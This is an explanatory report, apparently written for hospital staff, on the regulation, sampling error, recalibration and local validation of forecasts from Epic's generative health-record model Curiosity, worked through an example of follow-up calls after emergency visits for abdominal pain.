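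Users need enough information, as well as enough time, to review the software's suggestions. FDA recommends that the supplier describe the inputs, method, training data and validation results in plain language. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing data. In one of FDA's examples, a supplier trained software on 100,000 cases from ten sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The software was a device even though the user had plenty of time, because the supplier hadn't adequately disclosed the inputs or the make-up of the data, and the user couldn't see which variables had influenced the suggestions.

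Waxler and colleagues have published much more about Curiosity's data than that supplier disclosed. For an individual patient, however, a forecast of 12% is only a count of the timelines that contain an admission. The nurse could read those 12 timelines to learn what might happen to the patient, but they wouldn't show which parts of her record raised the risk. Reading the record is valuable because it lets the nurse judge the patient independently, but it doesn't show how the model reached 12%.

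FDA has not ruled out generative models. The official said large language models could meet the criterion if they let a professional review the basis of a recommendation. But the mammogram example suggests that the calls will probably fail the criterion unless Epic shows the nurse what influenced each forecast. The hospital should ask whether Epic has sought FDA's view, either through a formal request for classification (a 513(g)) or through the agency's early-feedback process.

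It should also set a review date, because FDA's rules may change. The agency's commissioner, Martin Makary, said in January that it was developing a "new regulatory framework for AI", according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026).

### Change control plans

If the forecast is a device, replacing the model can require another FDA review. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, a supplier can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If FDA authorises the plan, the supplier can make the changes in it without applying again.

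FDA's guidance on AI devices, first issued in final form in December 2024, recommends that the supplier describe the planned changes, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For a forecast of return visits after abdominal pain, Epic might plan to retrain the model each year on newer Cosmos records. It could commit to releasing each new version only if its AUROC was no lower than the old version's and its forecasts near 10% stayed within two percentage points of observed risk. If the new version failed either test, hospitals would keep the old one.

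The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A plan for the abdominal pain forecast could cover retraining on newer records, but not an extension to children or to pancreatic cancer. A much larger model that also analysed scans would probably need a new application.

These plans exist only for devices that go through FDA review. If the forecast is exempt, or FDA chooses not to enforce the rules, Epic can replace the model without a federal check on the new version. The hospital then has to require notice and test results in its contract before it decides how to handle updates in practice.

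### Vendor disclosure ends on December 28

Another federal rule gives hospitals some of this information until December 28, 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024) created it in January 2024 as part of the certification programme for record software. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. Since January 2025, a supplier that includes a predictive tool in such software has had to give users 31 "source attributes", including the tool's funding, intended patients, training data, validation, known risks and monitoring. The supplier must also apply risk management to the tool. ONC calls these disclosures the "AI model card" requirements (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026).

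ONC proposed removing the model cards in December 2025 and did so in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5. It had proposed eliminating 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC scaled back its plans significantly, and it eliminated 14 in the end. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on October 28 and takes effect on December 28, except for a few amendments that follow on January 1, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

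The integrated version of Curiosity, due in March 2027, will therefore arrive about two months after the duty to provide a model card ends.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives ONC's reasons for removing the cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents suppliers of electronic health records, welcomed the final rule overall, though its brief statement doesn't mention the cards. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety.

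The commenters have the better argument. A nurse making eight calls a week has no reason to read 31 items about a model, but the analyst who approves the retrospective test does. ONC's reliance on FDA has also been less convincing since January, when FDA stopped enforcing device rules for many single risk scores. A forecast covered by that policy will have neither FDA review nor a mandatory model card.

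Nonalgorithmic supports the case for outside checks with records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human clinical review. People who saw only the final decisions would miss this 22-point difference. The figures don't measure Curiosity's accuracy, because approving payment is a different task from forecasting admission.

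A hospital can require Epic by contract to provide the 31 attributes and update them with every new version of the model. It should also save the cards for its existing predictive tools before December 28. If the department already uses a readmission score, that score's card will be useful for comparison when Curiosity arrives.

### Section 1557 and the demographic tokens

The nondiscrimination rule applies whether or not FDA considers a forecast a device. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and HHS, the federal health department, published the current rule on May 6, 2024. One provision, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits a hospital from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support decisions about patient care (copied in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use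 of patient care decision support tools*).

Since May 1, 2025, hospitals have also had a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The HHS Office for Civil Rights has confirmed that the rule covers AI and predictive analytics.

A hospital can easily tell that Curiosity uses sex, race and age, because its inputs include tokens for them. The abdominal pain forecast therefore belongs on the hospital's list from the first day. But very long records lose those tokens, so race can directly influence the forecasts for some patients and not others. The hospital should examine both groups.

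If the hospital removed the race token, it would still be responsible under the general prohibition, which covers discrimination through any tool, whatever its inputs. A model can still pick up differences between groups from diagnoses, prescriptions and patterns of visits. For example, if patients from one group have had less access to care, their records may contain fewer return visits, and the model's forecasts for them may be too low.

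The rule doesn't prescribe a particular remedy. National Law Review says that one factor in judging a hospital's efforts is whether it has a process for evaluating its tools. That process may include asking the developer for information, reading medical journals and analysing complaints. For the calls, the hospital could ask Epic for results by race, sex and age, record what it receives, and measure differences between these groups among its own patients. It should keep the record even if the results look good, since it may have to show what it did.

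### Device rules and the AI Act in the European Union

European hospitals start under stricter rules. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 26, 2021, expressly counts products intended for the prediction or prognosis of disease as medical devices. The regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose basis a professional can review.

Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A supplier could argue that the abdominal pain calls belong in class IIa, because they only add a check after the doctor has decided to send the patient home. A regulator might choose a higher class, because a patient with appendicitis who gets no call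 could end up much sicker. In all three classes, a notified body (an independent organisation that assesses devices) must examine the product before it is sold.

That requirement also matters under the AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk under the Act if device law requires a notified body to assess it. The supplier can combine the documents for the two laws, and the notified body checks compliance with both in one assessment. The Act adds requirements on training data, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy. The data must suit the place where people will use the system, so Epic would have to explain why records from mostly American hospitals are suitable for patients in Denmark or the Netherlands.

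The EU postponed these requirements in 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, they now apply from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include triaging emergency patients, the date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The calls take place after discharge, so they probably don't count as triage, but a forecast used to decide who sees a doctor first would. The Medical Device Regulation applies throughout, so the delay doesn't allow a supplier to sell an unassessed forecast.

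Once the AI Act's duties apply, the hospital has its own obligations as the "deployer" of a high-risk system. It must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell staff before they start working with it. If it finds a serious incident, it must inform the supplier and the authorities. For the calls, the hospital could give the chief nurse authority to stop them and keep each forecast with a record of what the nurse did. For an Annex III use such as triage, a public hospital must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it starts using the system.

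In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the classification rules for medical software and moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements would not apply directly. If a hospital's contract with Epic runs beyond 2028, it should make Epic responsible for meeting whatever rules apply by then.

### The United Kingdom and the Foresight dispute

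Great Britain regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. In England, an NHS hospital that introduces a health IT system must also follow a clinical safety standard, DCB0160. A trained clinician leads this work, which includes keeping a log of hazards and writing a case for why the system is safe to use. For the calls, the hazards would include a forecast that arrives after the nurse has gone home.

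The main British dispute about generative clinical models concerns their training data. Researchers trained a national version of Foresight on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, inside a secure NHS computing environment. The records included data that family doctors had supplied for Covid-19 research. In 2025 the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had consulted them, and questioned whether training the model fell within that purpose. NHS England paused the work.

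The doctors objected to the purpose for which the records were used, as well as to the risk of a leak. Keeping the records in the secure environment is a good answer to fears of a leak, and the team had approval for Covid-19 research. But a model that learns to continue any health record can forecast heart attacks as readily as the effects of Covid-19, so that approval doesn't obviously cover everything the finished model can do. A British hospital should ask a supplier which permissions covered the training data and whether they extend to routine care.

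### Uses that nobody listed

Purpose is also a difficulty in device law, because American and European regulators classify software by its intended use. The supplier of an ordinary readmission score states that use before sale. But if a department starts using Curiosity to count frequent attenders, no supplier has stated that use.

FDA partly deals with this by classifying each software function separately, so one product can contain both an exempt function and a regulated one. This is similar to the hospital keeping a separate file for each use. But someone still has to identify the functions. Under American law, a product's intended use depends on the supplier's objective intent, which regulators can infer from the supplier's claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale.

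A developer can argue that a model able to count any outcome resembles a statistics package. The company that sells the package isn't responsible for every formula a hospital fits with it, and by the same reasoning Epic should answer only for the forecasts it names and promotes. This reading keeps the supplier's task manageable and lets hospitals study rare outcomes for which no company would pay for an application.

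A critic can reply that, unlike a statistics package, Curiosity comes already trained on 118 million patients, with a forecast ready for each person in the department. Epic's chief executive has also promoted its ability to offer answers where no published study exists. That seems to invite users to ask new questions, which conflicts with FDA's advice that professionals should see the validation behind a recommendation, because a nurse has no validation results to review if nobody has tested the forecast.

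The critic is right about the forecasts that Epic makes easy to produce and encourages staff to use. The argument is harder to extend to every outcome the model could generate, because no supplier can validate an unlimited list. FDA's 2026 guidance has no example of a model whose users choose which outcome to predict after it is sold, so a hospital can't use the guidance to tell where Epic's responsibility would end.

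European law is clearer, but demanding for hospitals. Under the Medical Device Regulation, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The AI Act similarly treats a deployer as the provider if the deployer changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The department that counted frequent attenders could therefore make its hospital responsible for technical documentation and a conformity assessment. Hospitals can make devices for their own use under lighter rules, but they need a quality management system and must show why no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs.

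The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose AI models, in force since August 2, 2025, but they probably don't cover Curiosity. Under the Commission's guidelines, the two main indicators that a model is general-purpose are that its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and that it can generate language, images or video. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the largest Curiosity model, this gives 6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹², or about 10²², which is a tenth of the threshold. The model also produces medical codes, not language.

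Until regulators settle the matter, the hospital can limit the uncertainty through its contract and software settings. The contract should require Epic to list the outcomes, patients and actions for which it accepts the role of manufacturer, or explain why it considers a forecast exempt. The hospital can then block all other forecasts with the setting that hides those without an approved file. Analysts could still explore new outcomes in old data, but they would need a new legal assessment before a nurse phoned anyone because of the result.

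## Turning simulated futures into usable probabilities

The department phones patients whose forecast risk is 10% or more, so the forecast should be close to a patient's real chance of returning and needing admission. The forecast can be wrong because the software draws a limited number of timelines, so the number that include a return and admission depends partly on luck. It can also be wrong because the model simulates these returns more or less often than they really happen. Drawing more timelines reduces only the error due to luck.

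Suppose k of a patient's n timelines contain the outcome. Let p be the share that would contain it if the software could draw an unlimited number, and r the patient's real risk. Then

k/n − r = (k/n − p) + (p − r).

The first bracket is the sampling error, which shrinks as the number of simulated timelines, n, grows. The second is the gap between the model and reality, which stays the same however many timelines the software draws.

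### How luck changes the call list

The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimated probability and n is the number of timelines. For the 52-year-old woman, with a p of 7% and 100 timelines, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many timelines.

Researchers often draw only 20 simulated timelines, as in *Context Clues* (2024) and *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026). A forecast from 20 timelines can only be a multiple of 5%, and two timelines with a return are enough to reach the department's 10% threshold. The software would flag a patient whose model risk is 5% in about 26% of runs, and miss a patient whose model risk is 15% in about 18% of runs. With 100 timelines, these error rates fall to about 3% and 6%.

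Because most patients have a low risk, random variation adds more names to the call list than it removes. If 700 of the department's 1,000 patients had a model risk of 2%, using 20 timelines would put about 42 of them on the list by chance, while using 100 would put almost none. The retrospective test must therefore use the same number of timelines as the live system, or it will estimate the workload incorrectly.

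Even with 100 timelines, some patients' results are unstable. The woman with a model risk of 7% reaches the threshold in about 16% of runs. If the software draws new timelines each time someone opens her record, there is a 27% chance that two runs will give different results on whether to call her. The nurse might see 7% in the morning and 11% after lunch, and reasonably assume that a new test result has arrived. The software can display this uncertainty, but it is simpler to calculate the forecast once, when the clinician signs the discharge, and store it.

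A supplier could also fix the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. The woman would then get the same forecast every time, but any chance error in it would remain. A hospital that wants to measure repeatability has to change the seed between runs.

### How many timelines are enough

Waxler and colleagues varied the number of simulated timelines for three groups of tasks. Performance improved steadily as the number increased, then began to level off at about 64. Forecasts of new disease were the most sensitive to the number, probably because most patients had a very low risk. The main test of those forecasts used 60 timelines. With 60, there is a 55% chance that none of the timelines for a patient with a 1% risk will contain the disease, and the patient then gets the same estimate as someone with no risk. Waxler and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason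 Curiosity had a lower AUROC than conventional models on most of these tasks.

The levelling off in accuracy doesn't show that 64 timelines are enough for the nurse's decision about one patient, because that accuracy is measured across thousands of patients, whose sampling errors partly cancel out. For a patient with a model risk of 10%, 64 timelines give a standard error of 3.75 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02², or 225 timelines.

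The computing time needed for extra timelines depends heavily on the software. In *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026) reproduced the ETHOS method and estimated that about 43,000 forecasts of 100 timelines each would take more than 1,500 hours on a powerful graphics processor, or roughly two minutes per forecast. They cut the time per forecast to about 14 seconds, mainly by storing intermediate calculations instead of repeating them for every new token. In *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) needed an average of 8 seconds to simulate 256 seven-day timelines for a patient at the University of Tokyo Hospital.

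At 8 seconds each, forecasts for the department's 1,000 patients would take just over two hours of computing per quarter. Updating forecasts for 500 inpatients every hour would be harder, because each round would take 67 minutes on the same equipment. Simulating month-long timelines would take even longer.

A larger model also needs more computing for each timeline. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of Curiosity with 4.3 billion parameters, so each token takes roughly four times as much computing as in the one-billion-parameter model. A supplier that wants to keep costs down after an upgrade might draw fewer timelines, which would lose some of the benefit of the better model.

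The new version also covers children and includes blood pressure and drug doses, so the hospital should reconsider uses it rejected because earlier versions left these out. The children's emergency department's proposal is now worth testing. The hospital should still reject the wards' deterioration forecast at intake, because the model receives at most one blood pressure reading per six-hour window and no record of the drugs nurses have given.

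### SCOPE and REACH

Counting ignores most of what the model calculates. At each step of a timeline, the model assigns a probability to the outcome token, but the count records only whether the software happened to draw it. Solo and colleagues developed two methods that use these probabilities to get more information from each timeline.

SCOPE, the Sum of Conditional Outcome Probability Estimates, starts with an ordinary timeline. At each step, the software records the probability that the next token is the outcome. It adds these probabilities up until the outcome occurs or the forecast period ends, then averages the totals over all timelines. Suppose the probabilities along one timeline are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the outcome never occurs. Counting scores this timeline as 0, while SCOPE scores it as 0.06.

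The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs equals p. If the outcome has probability q at some step, SCOPE adds q whether or not the outcome occurs. This is q too much if the outcome doesn't occur, which has probability 1 − q, and 1 − q too little if it does, which has probability q. The errors cancel on average because each size multiplied by its probability is q(1 − q).

REACH, Risk Estimation from Anticipated Conditional Hazards, prevents the outcome from occurring. At each step the software notes the outcome's probability, sets it to zero, rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draws the next token from those. It then calculates the chance that the outcome would have occurred somewhere along the way:

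1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₘ),

where q₁ to qₘ are the probabilities it noted. In the example this is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.059. The result is slightly below SCOPE's because REACH allows for the possibility that the outcome has already happened at an earlier step. As with SCOPE, the software averages the results over all timelines.

The difference between SCOPE and REACH matters more for likely outcomes. With three probabilities of 0.5, SCOPE gives 1.5, which can't be a probability, while REACH gives 0.875. Capping SCOPE's estimate at 1 fixes this but makes the method biased. Solo and colleagues proved that, for the same number of timelines, REACH never has more sampling error than counting or SCOPE, while SCOPE has no such guarantee.

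SCOPE can use one set of timelines for every outcome with almost no extra computation, whereas REACH needs some new simulation for each outcome. With REACH, if the outcome occurs in 7 of the woman's 100 timelines, the software must go back to just before the outcome in each of those 7 and generate a different ending.

Solo and colleagues tested both methods on 11 outcomes in MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital, and on 10 of them at the University of Chicago. They trained a model with about a billion parameters and gave it data from the first 24 hours of each hospital stay. For each method, they measured how many tokens the model had to generate per patient to stay within 0.01 of the AUROC that counting achieved with 100 timelines. These are some of the Boston results.

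| Outcome | Counting | SCOPE | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe hypernatraemia (very high blood sodium) | 51,000 | 599 | 611 |
| Death in hospital | 33,000 | 5,993 | 6,413 |
| Anaemia | 27,000 | 12,000 | 11,000 |
| Rapid heart rate | 24,000 | 27,000 | 21,000 |
| Admission to intensive care | 30,000 | 30,000 | 31,000 |

The median saving was 2.5-fold for SCOPE and 2.7-fold for REACH in Boston, and 3.2-fold and 3.4-fold in Chicago. The saving was largest for rare outcomes. If an outcome affects one patient in 10,000, counting how often it occurs in 100 simulated timelines per patient ranks a patient at ten times the average risk above an average patient only 9% of the time, because both usually score zero.

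Neither method saved anything for intensive care admission in Boston, though both did in Chicago. According to Solo and colleagues, earlier events in a timeline usually signal such an admission, so the probabilities along the way add little to the count. The same may be true of the abdominal pain forecast, because a simulated emergency visit already makes an admission much more likely. Both methods also require the outcome to be a single token. An emergency visit followed by an admission takes several, so Epic would have to add a special token for it.

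The two methods were about as well calibrated as counting. They are more efficient ways to estimate the model's p, so they can't correct a p that is wrong.

### Timelines that stop too early

Some timelines reach their maximum number of tokens before day 30. *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) treats such timelines as inconclusive rather than negative, since the event might still have happened later. Curiosity's formula also excludes them unless the outcome has already occurred. Excluding them can distort the forecast if they differ from the other timelines.

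Suppose a model simulates 100 timelines for a patient with several chronic illnesses. In 80 of them, little happens and the timeline reaches day 30; 4 of these include a return. The other 20 are full of tests and appointments and stop around day 15. Of these, 6 already include a return, and 3 more would have if the software had continued. If every timeline had reached day 30, the model's estimated risk would therefore be 13%. Curiosity's formula leaves out the 14 unfinished timelines without a return, which gives 10 out of 86, or 11.6%. Counting those 14 as negative would give 10%. Discarding all 20 unfinished timelines would give 5%, so the nurse wouldn't call.

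The estimate can also be too high. If none of the unfinished timelines would have contained a later return, the model's risk would be 10%, not 11.6%. The software can report the possible range by counting all 14 unfinished timelines first as negative and then as positive. Here the range is 10% to 24%, and the patient should get a call at either end of it.

Waxler and colleagues excluded from their tests any patient whose timelines were all inconclusive. In live use, such a patient would have no forecast. This is most likely to happen to people whose records have very many entries, who are often the sickest. The department should therefore send patients without a forecast to the nurse for review instead of treating a missing forecast as a low risk.

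Unfinished timelines can be rare. Akagi and colleagues allowed up to 7,000 steps for a seven-day forecast, and only two of their 26.5 million timelines failed to finish. Forecasts covering one month or two years need a higher step limit.

Timelines that end in death need a separate rule. The new version of Curiosity has a token for a recorded death, and a timeline in which the patient dies on day 12 is complete even though it never reaches day 30. If the software left it out as unfinished, the forecast risk of return would be too high.

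### Why a simulated frequency may not be a real risk

Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah argued in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026 that generative models of health records are simulators and that hospitals shouldn't treat them as ready-made predictors. They summarise the argument in *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The share of simulated timelines that include a readmission measures how often readmission occurs in the simulation, and staff who take it for a real probability could overtreat some patients and miss others.

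All risk models learn from past patterns, and a simulator with accurate frequencies is as good a predictor as any other, but training methods differ in how directly they make forecasts match observed rates. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression to past discharges makes its average forecast equal the observed rate in those discharges. Curiosity is trained to predict the next token, which does not directly make the share of simulated timelines with a return within 30 days match the share of patients who return. Small errors can also build up, because the model generates each token from a history that includes the tokens it has already simulated.

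Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, show both kinds of error in a related model. They simulated 14 days for 670 intensive care patients. Running 16 timelines per patient instead of 1 cut sampling error to a quarter, as the formula predicts. But 44.2% of the simulated patients started breathing support, compared with 29.7% of the real ones, and differences between the simulated and real records accumulated as the timelines grew longer. The same model had an AUROC of 0.937 for death in hospital when it forecast the risk directly from the patient's history, so a high AUROC for direct forecasts doesn't guarantee realistic timelines.

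Akagi and colleagues had better results. Without any correction, their simulator predicted close to the observed number of events for eight outcomes, including death in hospital and blood transfusion. However, they had adjusted it to the previous year's records, and they tested forecasts of no more than seven days on new patients at the hospital where they had trained it. Curiosity's forecast for the department, by contrast, covers 30 days and comes from a model trained mostly on other hospitals' patients.

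Bedi and colleagues therefore want developers to report how often timelines fail to finish, along with calibration and three other checks. Nagarathnam and colleagues, most of whom work at the developer, Epic, now recommend much of what these critics wanted, including tests of local calibration and timeline completion. Shah co-wrote both papers.

### Correcting the forecast for each outcome

If a model ranks patients well but its risks are too high or too low, analysts can recalibrate it without retraining. They compare past forecasts with what happened and fit a curve that converts each raw forecast into a corrected one. The standard method is logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, which *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) gives as

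logit(corrected risk) = a + b × logit(raw risk),

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). The intercept, a, moves all the forecasts up or down. The slope, b, changes how far apart they are. If a is 0 and b is 1, no correction is necessary, and a slope below 1 means that the raw forecasts were too extreme.

Suppose the department's timelines predict 60 returns among 1,000 patients, but only 40 occur. The fit might give *a* = −0.43 and *b* = 1. A raw forecast of 10% then becomes 6.7%, and a patient needs a raw forecast of about 14.6% to get a call. The department would get the same list by raising the threshold on the raw forecasts to 14.6%, but then the nurse would see "12%" beside a patient whose risk is about 8%.

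Recalibration can correct very large errors. *MedJev* (2026) describes a medical language model that predicted an average 31.2% risk of death for hospital patients, of whom 2.6% died. After recalibration, the average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 28.6 percentage points to 0.7, and the AUROC didn't change. Curiosity works differently, and its errors may never be this large.

Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, fits a series of steps that can only rise. It can correct errors of almost any shape, but it needs more data. In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), which tested three cancer survival models, Platt scaling improved all three, while isotonic regression mostly failed, probably because it fitted chance patterns in a small dataset. The department has roughly 480 returns in its retrospective test, so it could fit the two numbers for Platt scaling on the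 first two years and check them on the third.

Each outcome needs its own correction. Li and colleagues' simulation overestimated how many patients would start breathing support but underestimated how many would die in intensive care (5.3%, compared with an actual 7.6%), so lowering every risk would have made the death forecasts worse. After the researchers recalibrated 24 combinations of outcome and time period separately, the median calibration slope was 0.988.

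The correction also depends on the number of timelines. With the same model, forecasts based on 20 timelines vary more by chance than forecasts based on 200, so they tend to need a smaller slope. If Epic changes the number, analysts have to fit the curve again. They also need a rule for patients with no return in any timeline, because the logit of zero is undefined. A common solution is (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), where k is the number of timelines with a return and n is the total. This turns 0 out of 100 into about 0.5%.

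### Asking the model directly

Another way to avoid sampling error is to skip simulation. In *EveryQuery*, Chandak, Kondas and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes a patient's history and a question. The question specifies an event and a time period, such as death within a year, and can include conditions. The model returns a probability in a single calculation, so the same record and question always give the same answer. It learned from randomly generated questions about real records, so its forecasts are also zero-shot.

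Chandak and colleagues compared EveryQuery with a generative model that drew 20 timelines per patient. The generative model needed about 582 times as much computing. EveryQuery's average AUROC was 0.143 higher on MIMIC-IV and 0.127 higher at a large academic medical centre, with no significant difference on a third, smaller dataset. Its lead was generally greatest for rare outcomes, where 20 timelines are least adequate. A fairer test would also have included a generative model with several hundred timelines, or one using REACH.

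The generative model was better at predicting the outcome most relevant to the department, an emergency visit within 30 days. Among outpatients at the academic centre, 2.5% of whom had such a visit, its AUROC was 0.762, compared with 0.662 for EveryQuery. EveryQuery was better at predicting death within a year, with an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.855 for the generative model.

Direct answers can also contradict each other. A patient's chance of an event within 60 days can't be lower than the chance within 30. Probabilities estimated from complete timelines always satisfy this rule, because any event in the first 30 days also counts towards the 60. EveryQuery's forecasts rose consistently with the length of the period for 98.5% of patient and event combinations in MIMIC-IV, but for only 87.5% in the smallest dataset. EveryQuery also can't yet express every clinical question.

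A hospital or supplier can instead fine-tune a generative model, training it further on labelled examples of one outcome so that it predicts the risk directly. Waxler and colleagues propose this for Curiosity as an alternative to simulating more timelines. Fine-tuning removes sampling error, but each outcome needs its own labels and training run, as with a conventional model.

Research on how much accuracy fine-tuning adds is mixed. In *Context Clues*, zero-shot forecasts from 20 timelines did much worse than fine-tuned models, and none beat the best earlier model on any of three tasks. A year later, *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reported zero-shot forecasts that performed about as well as simple models fitted to pretrained models' internal summaries. For the phone calls, the department can start with simulation and ask for a fine-tuned version if the retrospective test is disappointing. For a rare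 cancer, it should ask for a comparison with a direct method from the start.

### What to require of the supplier

The hospital should ask Epic for five things before it tests a forecast. The last column lists standards the invented department might set.

| Item | What the supplier should provide | Standard for the abdominal pain calls |
|---|---|---|
| Number of timelines | The number drawn in live use, and whether the software counts outcomes or uses a method such as SCOPE or REACH | At least 225, or an equally small sampling error |
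| Repeatability | Two sets of forecasts for the same 1,000 records, with different random seeds | No more than 30 patients cross the 10% threshold between runs |
| Refresh time | Time from signed discharge to forecast on a busy day, and what triggers a new forecast | Within one hour, with no new forecast unless the record changes |
| Unfinished timelines | The share that stop early, overall and for patients with the longest records, and how the formula treats them | Under 1% overall; the nurse reviews patients who have no forecast |
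| Recalibration | The curve for this outcome, the records used to fit it and the number of timelines behind them | Fitted on the department's own discharges and checked on a later year |

The hospital can check the first four during the shared technical review, although longer forecasts will have a higher share of unfinished timelines. The file for each use should include the recalibration curve. The contract should also require Epic to give notice before changing the number of timelines, because a different number would alter the call list even if the model stayed the same.

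## Testing the model on the hospital's own patients

Even with enough timelines and a recalibration curve, the department still has to check how well the forecasts fit its own patients. It does this through local validation, which means testing a model on the records of the hospital that will use it. Local validation covers two stages of the approval process: the retrospective test on past discharges, and silent running, in which clinicians don't see the live forecasts.

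Both stages take months, and researchers at Yale have already tested Curiosity on almost exactly the department's question, so the department head might reasonably ask why the hospital should test it again.

### What the published results leave open

The Yale study, *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model*, covers adults who went to an emergency department with abdominal pain in 2022 and were sent home. After excluding anyone in Curiosity's training data, the researchers found 150,030 eligible patients in Epic Cosmos and drew a random sample of 3,000. The median age was 47, and 65.3% were women. For comparison, the team fitted a separate model for each outcome with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees.

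Within 30 days, 4.1% of the patients returned and needed admission, nearly the same rate as in the invented department. Curiosity predicted this outcome with an AUROC of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.87), compared with 0.70 (0.65 to 0.75) for XGBoost. Its PR-AUC was 0.37, compared with 0.13 for XGBoost and about 0.04 for random ranking.

The team also tested forecasts of the whole course of events. Curiosity's top forecast out of 36 possible courses was correct for 45.9% of patients, compared with 41.0% for XGBoost. The median edit distance, a measure of how many changes would turn the forecast sequence into the real one, was 1.28 for Curiosity and 1.40 for XGBoost. To test calibration, the researchers compared simulated and observed probabilities for 45 transitions from one event to another and found a median error of 1.30 percentage points.

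This is the best published evidence for the department's plan, and the lead over XGBoost in forecasting admission is too large to be chance. The calibration result is less useful. The median error was 1.30 points, so about half of the 45 transitions had larger errors, and the median doesn't show whether about 10% of patients given a 10% risk of returning and needing admission actually do. Only about 123 people in the sample had that outcome, so not many of them can have had forecasts near the threshold.

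The study also can't show how Curiosity performs on patients treated after its training period. The training records for the first Curiosity models run to April 2025, so the model had learned from other patients in the same health systems throughout 2022 and for more than two years afterwards. Those records included the drugs, coding habits and Covid-19 cases of 2022. In 2027 the department will need forecasts for a period that the training records may not cover.

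The study also did not test the model on live data. Cosmos combines each patient's records from different health systems, so if the live software reads only the department's own records, some patients' histories will be much shorter than those in the study.

The main Curiosity evaluation split patients at random, so it doesn't test the model on later years either, and Waxler and colleagues leave such tests to future work. They also defined diseases mainly by diagnosis codes, visit types and dates, which they acknowledge don't always match what happened. If a patient has a stroke while travelling and the hospital there doesn't contribute to Cosmos, a correct forecast of stroke may count as a false alarm.

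Some of their test groups also had an artificially high share of events. For sudden worsening of chronic diseases, such as asthma attacks, they sampled extra cases where necessary so that at least 500 of about 5,000 patients had the event. This has little effect on AUROC but raises positive predictive value, so an asthma clinic can't assume that the same share of the patients it flags would go on to have an attack.

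### Lessons from Epic's earlier models

Hospitals have had trouble before with Epic forecasts that looked accurate on one measure. In 2026, Hooker, Rossom and colleagues published a validation of Epic's Opioid Risk Score, which forecasts whether a patient will be diagnosed with opioid use disorder or have an overdose within 12 months. They followed 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems. The c-statistic (AUROC) was 0.815, which they call excellent. But the score flagged 185 of the 2,362 patients who had the outcome, a sensitivity of about 8%, and only 6.9% of the patients it flagged had the outcome.

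The score classified 99.3% of patients correctly, but flagging nobody would have been correct for 99.7%. It underestimated the risk of patients who went on to have the outcome, so most of them, 2,177 people, never reached the threshold. Poor ranking wasn't the cause, because flagged patients had about 20 times the average risk and a lower threshold would have caught more of the patients the score missed. A clinic that checked only the c-statistic, which measures ranking, would not have known about the missed patients.

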